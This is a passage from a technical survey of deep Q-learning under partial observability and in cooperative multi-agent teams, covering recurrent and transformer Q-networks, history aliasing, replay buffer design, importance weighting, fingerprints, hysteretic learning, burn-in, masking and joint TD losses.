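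Pong was an exception. On nine other flickering games, the only statistically significant difference was on Beam Rider, where the DQN scored 1,686 and DRQN 618. With ordinary screens, DRQN was far better on Frostbite (2,875 against 519), much worse on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923) and not significantly different on the other seven games. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence was a workable alternative to stacking screens but had no systematic advantage. Memory can add little in these games, since four ordinary screens make them fully observable and ten flickering screens include five visible ones on average. However, when both networks trained on ordinary screens and then played with flickering ones, DRQN consistently kept more of its score.

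DRQN's input left out the agent's own actions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, added them, pairing each observation with the action that preceded it. Simply appending the action code worked badly, because 18 numbers sat beside 3,136 image features, so they first expanded the code to 512 numbers with an extra layer. They also gave a reason of their own for including actions: training on ten-step stretches cuts the observation sequence short, so the network can't work out the missing actions from it. They compared their network, ADRQN, with DRQN and a single-agent version of DDRQN, which processes actions separately from observations. These are the average scores with half the screens blanked out:

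| Game | DRQN | DDRQN | ADRQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 1.6 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Chopper Command | 1,090 | 1,040 | 1,608 |
| Asteroids | 871 | 1,033 | 1,040 |
| Double Dunk | −14.4 | −13.0 | −13.0 |
| Frostbite | 674 | 393 | 2,003 |

ADRQN makes a large gain on Frostbite but does no better than DDRQN on Asteroids and Double Dunk. With every screen visible, the three networks scored about the same. The Pong result needs some caution because DRQN scored 1.6 here and 12.1 in Hausknecht and Stone's own test, and this gap between implementations is bigger than the gain from adding actions.

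### Windows, transformers and newer recurrent cells

The simplest alternative to recurrence is a fixed window, in which the network receives only the last $k$ observations and actions. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) cites benchmark results from 2023 in which stacking recent observations was competitive with other kinds of memory. However, the window may have to be very long. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) uses a T-shaped maze in which the agent finds out at the start which way to turn at the far end. If the corridor has $2n$ cells, the agent needs a window of more than $2n$ steps to reach the goal.

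A transformer also reads a window, but it learns which steps to use. At each step it combines the current and earlier observations, with weights that depend on their content, so information from 40 steps ago doesn't have to pass through 40 updates of a hidden vector. Esslinger and colleagues built a Q-network this way, DTQN, with a window of 50 observations. On nearly all their single-agent memory tasks, it learned faster than DRQN and ended with a higher success rate. DRQN often did well, but in some grid mazes its success rate collapsed soon after it began to learn, and in one of them it took as many as a million steps to recover. A DQN without memory never got above 50% success on any task.

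Part of this success comes from the training method rather than the transformer. DTQN computes Q-values for every step in its window, and Esslinger and colleagues trained it on all of them. When they trained only on the last step, the success rate in a card-matching game fell from 89.8% to 9.0%, and the average success rate over three tasks fell from 87.8% to 52.7%. When they instead changed how the layers fit together or how the network encodes time, that average stayed between 74.5% and 89.1%.

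An ordinary recurrent network multiplies its hidden vector by the same matrix at every step, which tends to make old information fade or blow up. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, revived an older idea that uses a hidden vector of complex numbers and a unitary matrix, which preserves the vector's length. They replaced a GRU with each of three versions of this cell and tested them on seven partially observable tasks, including a maze with a corridor of length 75. On RockSample, where a rover must judge rocks with a noisy sensor, and on the survival game Craftax, the new cells earned up to two to three times the baselines' reward. The agents trained with PPO, which learns a policy directly, and each acted alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to Q-learning in teams.

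### When the summary merges different histories

Any encoder can give two histories the same or nearly the same summary. This is harmless if the histories call for the same behaviour. In the Dec-Tiger counter, "left" and "left, right, left" both give 1, and after both the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. A summary that keeps only the last sound also merges "left, left" with "right, left", although the tiger is on the left with probability 0.970 after the first and 0.5 after the second. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) use the term aliasing when histories with different beliefs share a summary.

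Q-learning treats the summary as a state. This is exact only if the summary and action predict the reward as well as the full history and action do, and the next summary depends on the past only through the current summary and action. A hidden vector need not meet either condition. Training adjusts $f$ to reduce the error in the Q-values, but this does not guarantee that histories needing different actions get different summaries.

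Sinha and colleagues (2024) proved what happens when $f$ is fixed and the learner keeps a table with one entry for each summary and action. Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy, which chooses actions while the learner collects data, and let $P_\mu(s \mid z)$ be how often the environment is in state $s$ when the summary is $z$, in the long run under $\mu$. If every entry gets updated infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably, Q-learning converges to the solution of

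$$Q_\mu(z, a) = \sum_s P_\mu(s \mid z)\, R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P_\mu(z' \mid z, a) \max_{a'} Q_\mu(z', a').$$

This is the Bellman equation of an artificial MDP whose states are the summaries. The belief $P(s \mid \tau)$ given a full joint history doesn't depend on any agent's policy, but $P_\mu(s \mid z)$ averages the beliefs of all the histories with summary $z$, weighting each by how often $\mu$ produces it. If those histories have different beliefs, the average depends on $\mu$.

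The last-sound summary shows how much this can matter. Suppose one agent always listens, and the other learns by undiscounted Q-learning on its last sound alone. In one dataset, the learning agent listens again with probability 0.5 after any sound. In the other, it listens again with probability 0.9 after a left sound and 0.1 after a right sound. In both datasets, it opens a random door when it doesn't listen.

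| | Even-handed data | Lopsided data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger on the left when the last sound was left | 0.85 | 0.953 |
| Tiger on the left when the last sound was right | 0.15 | 0.385 |
| Learned value of opening right after a left sound | −7.5 | 3.78 |
| Learned value of opening left after a right sound | −7.5 | −33.3 |
| Learned value of listening after a right sound | −9.5 | −0.98 |
| Learned value at the start | −9.5 | −0.60 |
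| Actual return of the learned policy | −9.5 | −53.8 |

With the even-handed data, the agent learns to open the door away from the first sound, and its estimate of −9.5 is correct. With the lopsided data, it learns to listen until it hears a left sound and then open the right-hand door. The policy that generated the lopsided data usually stops listening as soon as it hears a right sound, so any left sound in that data usually follows only other left sounds and is strong evidence. But the learned policy keeps listening through any number of right sounds and opens the right-hand door at the first left one. It therefore always opens the right-hand door, which is wrong half the time and loses 46 on average, and it loses another 7.8 by listening.

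More data from the same behaviour wouldn't help, because −0.60 is already the exact solution of the equation. The counter avoids this problem because the histories it merges share a belief, so its values are the same under both behaviours.

Sinha and colleagues found the same dependence in an experiment with six states and two observations, where the summary was the latest observation. They ran Q-learning on data from three behaviour policies, and the learned policies had returns of 0, 1.064 and 2.633. A search through all deterministic policies that use this summary found a best return of 2.633, so only one of the three behaviour policies led to the best policy.

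### Ways to limit the damage

The policy can also depend on the time step. Sinha and colleagues' periodic method keeps separate Q-tables for, for example, odd and even steps, which in effect adds a small clock to the summary. In the six-state task, the best policy that alternates between two rules has a value of 6.793. The method found this policy with one behaviour policy, but with two others it learned policies with values of 1.064 and 0.532, so the clock helps only if the data are suitable.

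Random choices can also help, because a stochastic policy can do better than any deterministic one when the summary merges situations that need different actions. Ordinary Q-learning ends in a deterministic policy. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) analyses versions with an added term in the objective that can reward randomness. These also converge and usually give a stochastic policy, though the limit still depends on the behaviour policy.

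One can also change how the agent explores. In *Commit to the Bit*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) studied a corridor where many positions look identical. Walking right all the way gives a reward of 0, and leaving on the left gives −1. Plain Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors. Their variant, which repeats its chosen action until the observation changes, quickly found the best policy. They proved that it converges to the best reactive policy as long as that policy would stay the best if the agent entered each group of identical-looking positions at different points. The method suits observations that stay the same for a while. A hidden vector changes at almost every step, so the agent would rarely hold an action for more than one step.

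For fixed windows, a longer memory reduces the loss under a known condition. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, proved that Q-learning on the last $N$ actions and $N+1$ observations converges, given enough exploration. Once the window is full, the learned policy's expected loss compared with the best history-based policy is at most

$$\frac{2 R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_t \gamma^t L_t,$$

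where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. To get $L_t$, one starts from two beliefs about the state at the beginning of the window, the correct one and the long-run average under the exploration policy. One then updates both on the observations and actions in the window, and $L_t$ measures how far apart they still are on average, for the worst choice of policy. If the observations soon make the starting belief irrelevant, a property called filter stability, the loss can shrink exponentially as $N$ grows. The T-shaped maze lacks this property, since nothing in the corridor repeats the clue from the start.

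The number of possible windows also grows exponentially with window length. In the original Dec-Tiger it is $2^{N+1} \times 3^N$, which is 432 for $N = 3$ and about 121 million for $N = 10$.

### What the theorems leave out

These results assume a fixed summary, and most also assume a table and an unchanging behaviour policy. A deep recurrent Q-network has none of these. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) proves convergence for recurrent Q-learning, but it also assumes a table, with a separate value for each summary and action. Kara (2026) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* that even linear Q-learning converges only in special cases, such as when the features sort the inputs into bins, which is equivalent to using a table. Linear Q-learning can also fail to converge in an ordinary MDP,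 so merged histories are not the only cause.

The summary also changes during training, because the weights of $f$ are learned. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) studies a related case, a memory rule with adjustable parameters. For each setting of the parameters, a version of Q-learning with randomised choices converges to a limit that depends on the setting. Further Q-learning can't recover information the memory rule has discarded, so the paper treats the choice of rule as a separate optimisation problem.

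In a team, the value of even a complete local history changes as the partners learn. Compressing that history adds a further loss, which more memory can reduce. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, gave each agent a fixed number of memory values and a policy that chooses the next value along with the action. Their algorithm uses a known model to improve one agent's policy at a time, so it is a planning method rather than Q-learning. On standard Dec-POMDP benchmarks it matched leading planners despite the limited memory, and its returns rose as the agents got more memory values.

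## Storing and replaying joint experience

For a team with recurrent networks, the replay buffer differs from the Atari version in two ways. It keeps steps in order, because a recurrent network has to read a history from the beginning. It also keeps the agents' experience together, because the reward depends on all their actions.

### What the buffer holds

For every time step of an episode, the buffer stores

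- each agent's observation and the action it took,
- the shared reward,
- a flag that is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise,
- the actions each agent can choose from at the next step,
- often the state $s$, for use in training only.

CleanMARL's *Monotonic Value Function Factorization* lists the same fields for an open-source implementation of QMIX, a popular method that combines the agents' local Q-functions into a joint one.

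The list of available actions matters because the TD loss uses the value of the best next action. In the StarCraft II battles of *QMIX* (2018), each agent controls one army unit, which sees enemies up to a distance of 9 but can attack only those within 6. Without the list, the action with the highest value could be an attack on a visible enemy that is out of range. No agent ever makes that attack, so no reward corrects its value, and the error spreads to the values of earlier actions.

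Here is a complete record of a three-step Dec-Tiger episode. The agents follow the same policies as earlier. Agent 1 waits for a lead of two sounds before it opens a door, and agent 2 always listens.

| Step | Observations of agents 1 and 2 | Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Reward | Episode over | Available next | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nothing, nothing | listen, listen | −2 | 0 | all | tiger left |
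| 1 | left, left | listen, listen | −2 | 0 | all | tiger left |
| 2 | left, right | open right, listen | +9 | 1 | none | tiger left |

A Q-learning update needs the joint history, the joint action, the reward and the next joint history, $(\tau, a, r, \tau')$. For step 1 these are

$$\tau_1 = (\text{nothing}, \text{listen}, \text{left}), \qquad \tau_2 = (\text{nothing}, \text{listen}, \text{left}),$$

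$$a = (\text{listen}, \text{listen}), \qquad r = -2,$$

$$\tau_1' = (\text{nothing}, \text{listen}, \text{left}, \text{listen}, \text{left}), \qquad \tau_2' = (\text{nothing}, \text{listen}, \text{left}, \text{listen}, \text{right}).$$

All of it comes straight from the table. An agent's history at step 1 is its column of observations down to that row, interleaved with its actions from the rows above. The next history adds the action from row 1 and the observation from row 2. Step 2 ends the episode, so its update uses the reward alone and needs no next history. (If a time limit had cut the episode off instead, the last step would still have a successor, and the buffer would need one more row of observations.)

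The buffer therefore doesn't need to store a separate history for each step. Writing out the history at every step of a 60-step episode would take $1 + 2 + \dots + 60 = 1{,}830$ observations per agent, whereas the episode record holds 60. The learner doesn't need to rebuild the histories one at a time either, because a recurrent network that reads the sequence once produces a hidden vector, and hence Q-values, at every step. CleanMARL's basic QMIX code still stores most observations twice, because it keeps both an "observation" and a "next observation" for each step, and the next observation of step 0 is the observation of step 1. Its memory-efficient version keeps one copy and reads the next observation from the following row.

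### Why the record is joint

Because the joint history is Markov, a recorded step $(\tau, a, r, \tau')$ remains a valid sample of the reward and next history that follow $\tau$ and $a$, even after the team's policies change.

An agent that keeps only its own column of the table loses this guarantee. Let $-i$ stand for all the agents except $i$. The reward that agent $i$ can expect after its own history and action is

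$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \tau_i, a_i] = \sum_{\tau_{-i}} P(\tau_{-i} \mid \tau_i) \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid \tau_{-i})\, R(\tau, a).$$

The teammates' policies set the probability of the teammates' present actions, $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid \tau_{-i})$, and their earlier actions affect which histories they are likely to have, $P(\tau_{-i} \mid \tau_i)$. When the teammates learn, both probabilities change, so old samples no longer reflect the current ones. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it arises even if the environment itself never changes.

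In an example one-step task, a team of two agents earns 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 chose A 90% of the time when the agents gathered the data, but now chooses it 10% of the time.

| Agent 1's action | Value learned from the old data | True value now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Agent 1 keeps choosing A, and the team usually earns nothing. Extra replay doesn't help, because 0.9 is already the correct average of the stored data, which are the wrong data to learn from.

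A joint Q-function trained on the same episodes learns that (A, A) is worth 1, (B, B) is worth 0.5 and the mixed pairs are worth 0. Agent 2's change of habit affects how often each pair appears, but not its value. If agent 1 chose at random, (B, B) makes up 5% of the old data, so the Q-function learns its value more slowly. Exploration can fix this by providing more samples of (B, B).

### Replay for agents that learn separately

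Many early deep methods nevertheless used independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns a local Q-function from its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This avoids the exponentially many joint actions, but replay then has the problem shown in the table above.

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) describes how earlier work had dealt with replayed experience becoming outdated as other agents' policies change. Foerster and other co-authors had switched replay off in 2016, and another group had kept only a short buffer of recent experience. Both approaches discard data, and the 2017 paper proposed two ways to keep the replay buffer instead.

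One is importance weighting. Alongside each step, the buffer stores the probability that the teammates' policies gave to the actions they took. When the learner draws the step later, it multiplies the squared TD error by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid \tau_{-i})}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid \tau_{-i})}.$$

In the example, an old step where agent 2 chose A gets the weight $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, and an old step where it chose B gets $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The weighted average reward for agent 1's choosing A is then

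$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.11 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 \times 0}{0.9 \times 0.11 + 0.1 \times 9} = 0.1,$$

which is the true value. But a tenth of the data now carries 90% of the weight, and 100 old steps give an estimate about as precise as 12 fresh ones would. Foerster and colleagues limited this kind of noise by clipping the weights to between 0.01 and 2. Clipping has its own price. With the weight of 9 cut down to 2, the estimate in the example becomes $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$, better than 0.9 but more than three times too high.

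In a Dec-POMDP the correction is also only approximate. The ratio accounts for the teammates' actions at the replayed step, but a full correction would also have to account for $P(\tau_{-i} \mid \tau_i)$ and the teammates' behaviour in later steps. Foerster and colleagues derived the Bellman equation for this case and concluded that these additional terms are intractable.

Their other method, the fingerprint, leaves the old data as they are and gives the network information about their age. In principle, agent $i$'s Q-function would stop shifting if its input included the teammates' policies, but that would mean including all the weights of their networks. Foerster and colleagues observed that the network only needs to handle the weights that produced the data in the buffer, and that these follow a single path during training. The training iteration and the exploration rate $\epsilon$ at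 the time are enough to mark a place on that path, so they added both to each agent's observation. In the example, the network could then learn 0.9 for steps with an early fingerprint and 0.1 for steps with a recent one, and the agent would act on the recent value.

They tested both methods on StarCraft battles with three or five marines per side, against the game's own AI. The team's reward was the damage it did, plus its remaining health at the end. Each run lasted 2,500 episodes, with $\epsilon$ falling from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500. After every episode, the networks trained on ten stored episodes for three agents or six for five. One set of runs used feed-forward networks and the other used a GRU.

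Plain replay performed better than no replay in every setting, even though the replayed data was stale. With feed-forward networks, importance weights improved slightly on plain replay and fingerprints improved on it greatly, but combining the two gave no further benefit. The gains were smaller with recurrent networks. Neither method helped in the three-marine battles, although fingerprints still clearly helped in the five-marine battles. Importance weighting became less effective as exploration decreased, because most weights fell to around $\epsilon$ or below, so only a few steps contributed much to learning.

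The gains are smaller with a GRU because an agent's own history already reveals the many random moves that agents make early in training. Foerster and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear model to predict $\epsilon$ from the hidden vector halfway through an episode. The predictions were reasonably accurate even when the network had never received a fingerprint. A recurrent agent can thus partly infer when in training an episode was collected, at least in a game where bad play is easy to see. In the one-step task, its history would not contain this information.

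### Drawing the same episodes and learning less from bad surprises

Separate learning causes a further difficulty when each agent draws its own random sample from its own buffer. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two agents and two equally good joint actions, $(a_1, a_1)$ and $(a_2, a_2)$. If one agent draws episodes where $a_1$ was rewarded and the other draws episodes where $a_2$ was rewarded, they end up choosing mismatched actions and receive no reward.

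Their solution was to have all agents sample the same episodes and time steps. Each agent still has its own buffer, which holds only its own observations and actions and the shared reward. But all agents number episodes and steps in the same way and agree on a random seed before learning starts, so they can draw matching samples without communicating. This correlates their updates, so the agents tend to settle on the same solution. Old episodes still show how the teammates used to behave, so the data can still be out of date.

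Omidshafiei and colleagues combined this with hysteretic learning, an idea from 2007. The agent uses the normal learning rate when the TD error is positive and a smaller one when it is negative, because a bad outcome may only mean that a teammate was exploring.

To see the effect, return to the one-step task and suppose that agent 2 currently chooses A 30% of the time. Ordinary learning gives agent 1 a value of 0.3 for A and $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$ for B, so it moves towards B, and the team may get stuck with 0.5 when it could have 1. Now let the learning rate for negative errors be 0.4 times the normal one. A table entry settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. For A that means

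$$0.3\,(1 - Q) = 0.7 \times 0.4\, Q,$$

which gives $Q \approx 0.52$. The same calculation gives 0.43 for B. Agent 1 now prefers A, and if agent 2 learns in the same way, they can reach the better solution together.

However, a lower learning rate applies equally to losses caused by a teammate's exploration and losses caused by bad luck in the environment. In Dec-Tiger, for example, an agent that has heard a single sound might open the opposite door while its partner listens. The true value of this is −7.5, as calculated earlier, but with the same reduced rate the learned value settles at about 1.7, so an action that loses on average appears profitable. A joint Q-function doesn't need this optimism, because it learns the value of (A, A) from steps in which both agents chose A.

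Omidshafiei and colleagues tested hysteretic learning on grid worlds where agents must capture moving targets at the same moment. The only reward is +1 at the end. With two agents chasing one target on an 8×8 grid, recurrent independent learners earned 0.05 on average without hysteresis and 0.76 with it. When each of the two agents had its own target, and the targets vanished from view 30% of the time, learning without hysteresis was unstable on a 5×5 grid and failed on 6×6 and 7×7, while the hysteretic agents did well on all three. On the 6×6 grid, learning rates for negative errors between 0.1 and 0.6 of the normal rate all worked. As the calculation suggests, the agents' predicted returns were higher than their actual returns. These comparisons test only hysteresis. Omidshafiei and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates the effect of agents drawing the same episodes, so the case for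 that rests on the argument about mismatched samples.

### Whole episodes or fragments

A team's learner can replay complete episodes or fragments of them. The QMIX experiments replay complete episodes, with the GRU reading each one from its first step. CleanMARL's *Training details* explains that this makes the hidden vectors accurate because the full sequence is available. Long episodes require a lot of computation, so most recurrent reinforcement learning code cuts them into fixed-length fragments.

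A fragment that starts in the middle of an episode needs a starting hidden vector. The easiest choice is zeros, but the network then processes the fragment's first step as if it were the start of the episode. Suppose the buffer supplies only the last row of the Dec-Tiger record. Agent 1 has heard left twice, so opening the right door is worth 5.68 on average. Starting from zeros, its network receives almost the same input as it would if the agent had heard left only once, when opening that door is worth −7.5. Training then has to fit one value to both situations.

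Another option is to store the hidden vector that each agent had when it recorded the step. This vector carries the right information in an outdated form, because the network's weights have since changed and the current network would summarise the same history differently. Kapturowski et al. (2019) studied this problem, which they call representational drift, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. Their single-agent system, R2D2, combines stored hidden vectors with burn-in, in which the learner first runs the network over some steps before the fragment, without training on them, to update the hidden vector using the current weights. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games and was the first system to exceed human performance on 52 of them. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the replay method contributed.

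Later papers differ on whether storing the hidden vector is worthwhile. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019), which extends R2D2 with recorded demonstrations, found no improvement from stored vectors over a zero start with burn-in. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* uses both stored vectors and burn-in, and reduces drift further with much longer burn-in and shorter training sequences than R2D2 used. CleanMARL's code for a method that sums the agents' Q-values starts from zeros and runs the burn-in steps through both the current and target networks, since each needs its own hidden vector.

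Burn-in repairs the hidden vector, but gradients still cannot flow back past the start of a fragment. To learn to remember a clue, the network needs a gradient that runs from the step where the clue mattered back to the step where it appeared. In the T-shaped maze, where the agent learns at the start which way to turn at the end, fragments shorter than the corridor never contain both the clue and the turn. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (Morad, Lu et al., 2024) compared gradients from fragments with gradients from complete episodes and found that the fragments often gave a poor approximation.

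A compromise is to replay whole episodes but train on them in chunks. CleanMARL's recurrent QMIX carries the hidden state from one chunk to the next and truncates the gradient every ten steps by default. This keeps the hidden states accurate, but the gradient from a loss does not reach observations more than ten steps earlier.

The choice of fragments also determines how often each step is used in training. If an episode has ten steps and every four-step fragment must fit inside it, a step in the middle belongs to four possible fragments, but the last step belongs to only one. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore let fragments start anywhere from three steps before the episode to its last step, and discarded the empty positions. Every step then belongs to exactly four fragments. They found this especially important for learning quickly when the only reward comes at the end, since otherwise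 the learner rarely samples the step that contains it.

### Padding and masks

Graphics processors work on rectangular blocks of numbers, but episodes and fragments have different lengths, so implementations usually pad the short ones with zeros. If a batch contains Dec-Tiger episodes of two, three and seven steps, padding extends them all to seven steps and fills 9 of the 21 positions. The padding goes at the end, where it can't affect the hidden vectors of real steps.

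The learner also has to keep the padding out of the loss. It uses a mask $m$, which is 1 for a real step and 0 for a padded one. With $\delta_k^t$ for the TD error at step $t$ of sequence $k$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{k,t} m_k^t\, (\delta_k^t)^2}{\sum_{k,t} m_k^t}.$$

Dividing the summed loss by the number of real steps, here 12, stops it from shrinking just because a batch contains many short episodes. At the last real step, the end-of-episode flag removes the next step's value from the target but keeps the reward, so the network still learns from it. The mask removes all later steps from the loss. A program that masked the last real step by mistake would discard the +9 in the record above, and in a task with only a final reward it would have no reward to learn from.

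Padding wastes memory and computation, and it distorts methods that rescale inputs by their average over the batch. Morad and colleagues avoid it by storing complete episodes end to end on one long tape and listing where each begins. The learner makes a batch by picking episodes from the list and joining them. The recurrent memory resets at the start of each episode, so no information carries over between episodes, and the loss needs neither padding nor a mask. Their method improved sample efficiency and returns. It depends on recurrent cells whose update is associative, which means the steps can be combined in any grouping and a long tape can be processed in parallel. A GRU's update is not associative.

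The PyTorch documentation describes an intermediate approach for ordinary recurrent cells. Each stored step carries a flag that marks whether it begins an episode. While the agent acts, the program resets the hidden vector at each step that begins an episode. If a sampled sequence contains such a step after its first, the network module splits the sequence there and pads the parts.

### The cost of long sequences

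Replaying sequences takes a lot of computation when the observations are images. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, give the example of R2D2, which uses batches of 64 sequences, each with 40 steps of burn-in and 80 steps of training. Both the current network and the target network process every image, so each update takes $2 \times 64 \times 120 = 15{,}360$ passes through the image-processing layers. The update trains 5,120 Q-values, but they come from only 64 separate sequences, and neighbouring steps are very similar. Shorter sequences or less burn-in would reduce the computation but also give the network less context.

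Clark and colleagues instead fed the recurrent part with features from a fixed, pretrained image network. Because these features never change, the buffer can store them once, and only the current image has to go through the trainable layers. A batch of 256 independent Q-values, each with 160 steps of context, then takes 512 passes. On five Atari games, this method scored 22.9% higher than a standard recurrent network and took 84% less time. The higher score may partly reflect the longer memory, since the standard network had only 20 steps of context. Training it with a longer context would have taken over 300 hours.

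They also tried storing features from the network that was still learning. These go stale just as stored hidden vectors do, but performance fell only slightly. This suggests that a replay buffer can tolerate some staleness, though a stale hidden vector may do more harm than a single image's stale features because it feeds into every later step.

Most team benchmarks avoid the problem because their observations are short lists of numbers. In the battles used to test QMIX, an agent receives distances, positions and unit types. A batch of 32 episodes of 60 steps with three agents requires 5,760 passes through a small GRU per network, which takes little enough computation to make replaying whole episodes practical.

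### How much to keep, and how much to draw

QMIX's original replay settings have barely changed since 2018. The buffer holds the latest 5,000 episodes, and the learner draws 32 at random for each update. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same buffer and batch sizes in PyMARL, a standard code base for cooperative teams. *MA-JEPA* (2026) runs QMIX in PyMARL2, a tuned successor, with a larger batch and eight copies of the environment collecting data in parallel.

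| Implementation | Episodes in the buffer | Episodes per batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *QMIX* | 5,000 | 32 |
| PyMARL, in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 5,000 | 32 |
| PyMARL2, in *MA-JEPA* | 5,000 | 128 |
| CleanMARL, basic version | 5,000 | 10 |
| CleanMARL, recurrent version | 10,000 | 10 |

With one update per new episode, as in the QMIX experiments, and a batch of 32, the learner uses each episode about 32 times before it leaves the buffer. In those experiments, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 5% over 50,000 steps, or about 830 episodes if each lasts 60 steps. The learner therefore keeps sampling the almost random early episodes for thousands of episodes after the agents have stopped behaving that way.

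In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) compared buffers of 5,000 and 20,000 episodes for QMIX on StarCraft and found learning more stable with the smaller one. They recommend small buffers for teams, whereas single-agent deep Q-learning usually uses large ones. This is consistent with the claim that joint data stay valid, which covers only the reward and next observations that follow a given joint history and joint action. A large buffer still fills up with histories that a better team no longer encounters, and much of the network's training is then on those histories.

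Hu and colleagues also point to training targets that add up rewards over several steps. In the Dec-Tiger record, the rewards from step 0 onwards sum to $-2 - 2 + 9 = 5$, but only because agent 1 listened again and then opened the right-hand door. If agent 1 would now act differently after the first sound, that sum is out of date, even though each row is still accurate. Correcting the sum exactly requires importance weights, which are hard to calculate for a whole team. PyMARL2 mixes such multi-step sums into its targets, which is a reason to keep its buffer small.

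There is also some evidence for larger buffers. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) raised QMIX's buffer size from 5,000 to 200,000 and its batch size from 32 to 256 for warehouse robots, on the grounds that larger buffers give more diverse experience. Rewards in that task are rare, so a small buffer could discard the few successful episodes before the learner has used them much. But the same tuning also made the exploration period 100 times longer and training 10 times longer, and the paper calls the longer exploration critical, so it is unclear how much the larger buffer contributed.

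The best replay buffer size probably depends on how fast the team's behaviour changes and how rare useful episodes are. Results from a different kind of training are consistent with this. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) trained teams of language models on comparisons between better and worse outputs, using data from progressively earlier rounds of training. Older data lowered performance on two of the four tasks. It made no clear difference on the third, where training converged so quickly that even early data were good. On the fourth, the pattern reversed for one of the two training methods.

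A learner can also keep a large buffer and sample from it more selectively. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) does this for single agents whose environment changes over time, using priorities that adapt to the change. On four simulated control tasks, it improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods. In a team with separate learners, each learner's environment changes because its teammates' policies change, which can happen after every update. The method has not been shown to keep up with changes that frequent.

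## The temporal-difference loss and the target network

The learner computes a TD error from each replayed step $(\tau, a, r, \tau')$ and updates the weights to reduce it. It can compute a separate error for each agent or one error for the whole team, and this choice changes what the local Q-functions learn.

### Each agent's own loss

Independent Q-learning uses the single-agent loss with a local history in place of the state:

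$$L_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i - Q_i(\tau_i, a_i; \theta)\right)^2\right], \qquad y_i = r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(\tau_i', a_i'; \theta^-).$$

The maximum takes little compute because it covers only agent $i$'s own actions, and the network outputs all their values at once. But $r$ is the whole team's reward, so each agent's target includes all of it, regardless of which agents' actions produced it.

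### The joint loss

The alternative is one Q-function for the team. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, write its loss as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - Q(\tau, a; \theta)\right)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tau', a'; \theta^-).$$

This is the sampled form of the Bellman equation for joint histories, and it counts the reward once. The maximum is difficult to compute because it now ranges over joint actions. If each of $n$ agents has $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^n$ joint actions. The two agents in Dec-Tiger have 9, but five agents with ten actions each have 100,000, and the learner must find the best one for every step in the batch.

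Having so many joint actions can make the targets unreliable as well as slow to compute. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner choosing at random would need over a million samples to try all 100,000 joint actions in a single situation. The maximum therefore often falls on a joint action that the team has never tried there, so the network has to extrapolate its value. Li, Xie and Lu also counted how many of the next-step pairs of situation and joint action used in targets were missing from the replay buffer. The missing share soon fell to zero with one agent but stayed substantial as the number of agents grew.

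And since the agents can't use a joint Q-function while acting, they would still need local ones.

### Letting each agent maximise alone

Both problems become easier if the joint Q-function is built from local ones in such a way that the agents' separate best actions together form the best joint action. This is the individual-global-max condition, or IGM, which Amato credits to Son and colleagues (2019):

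$$\arg\max_{a} Q(\tau, a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(\tau_1, a_1),\; \dots,\; \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(\tau_n, a_n)\Big).$$

If IGM holds at $\tau'$, the learner finds the joint maximum by picking the highest-valued action from each local network. With five agents and ten actions per agent, this requires 50 local values instead of 100,000 joint ones. The agents can make the same local choices after training.

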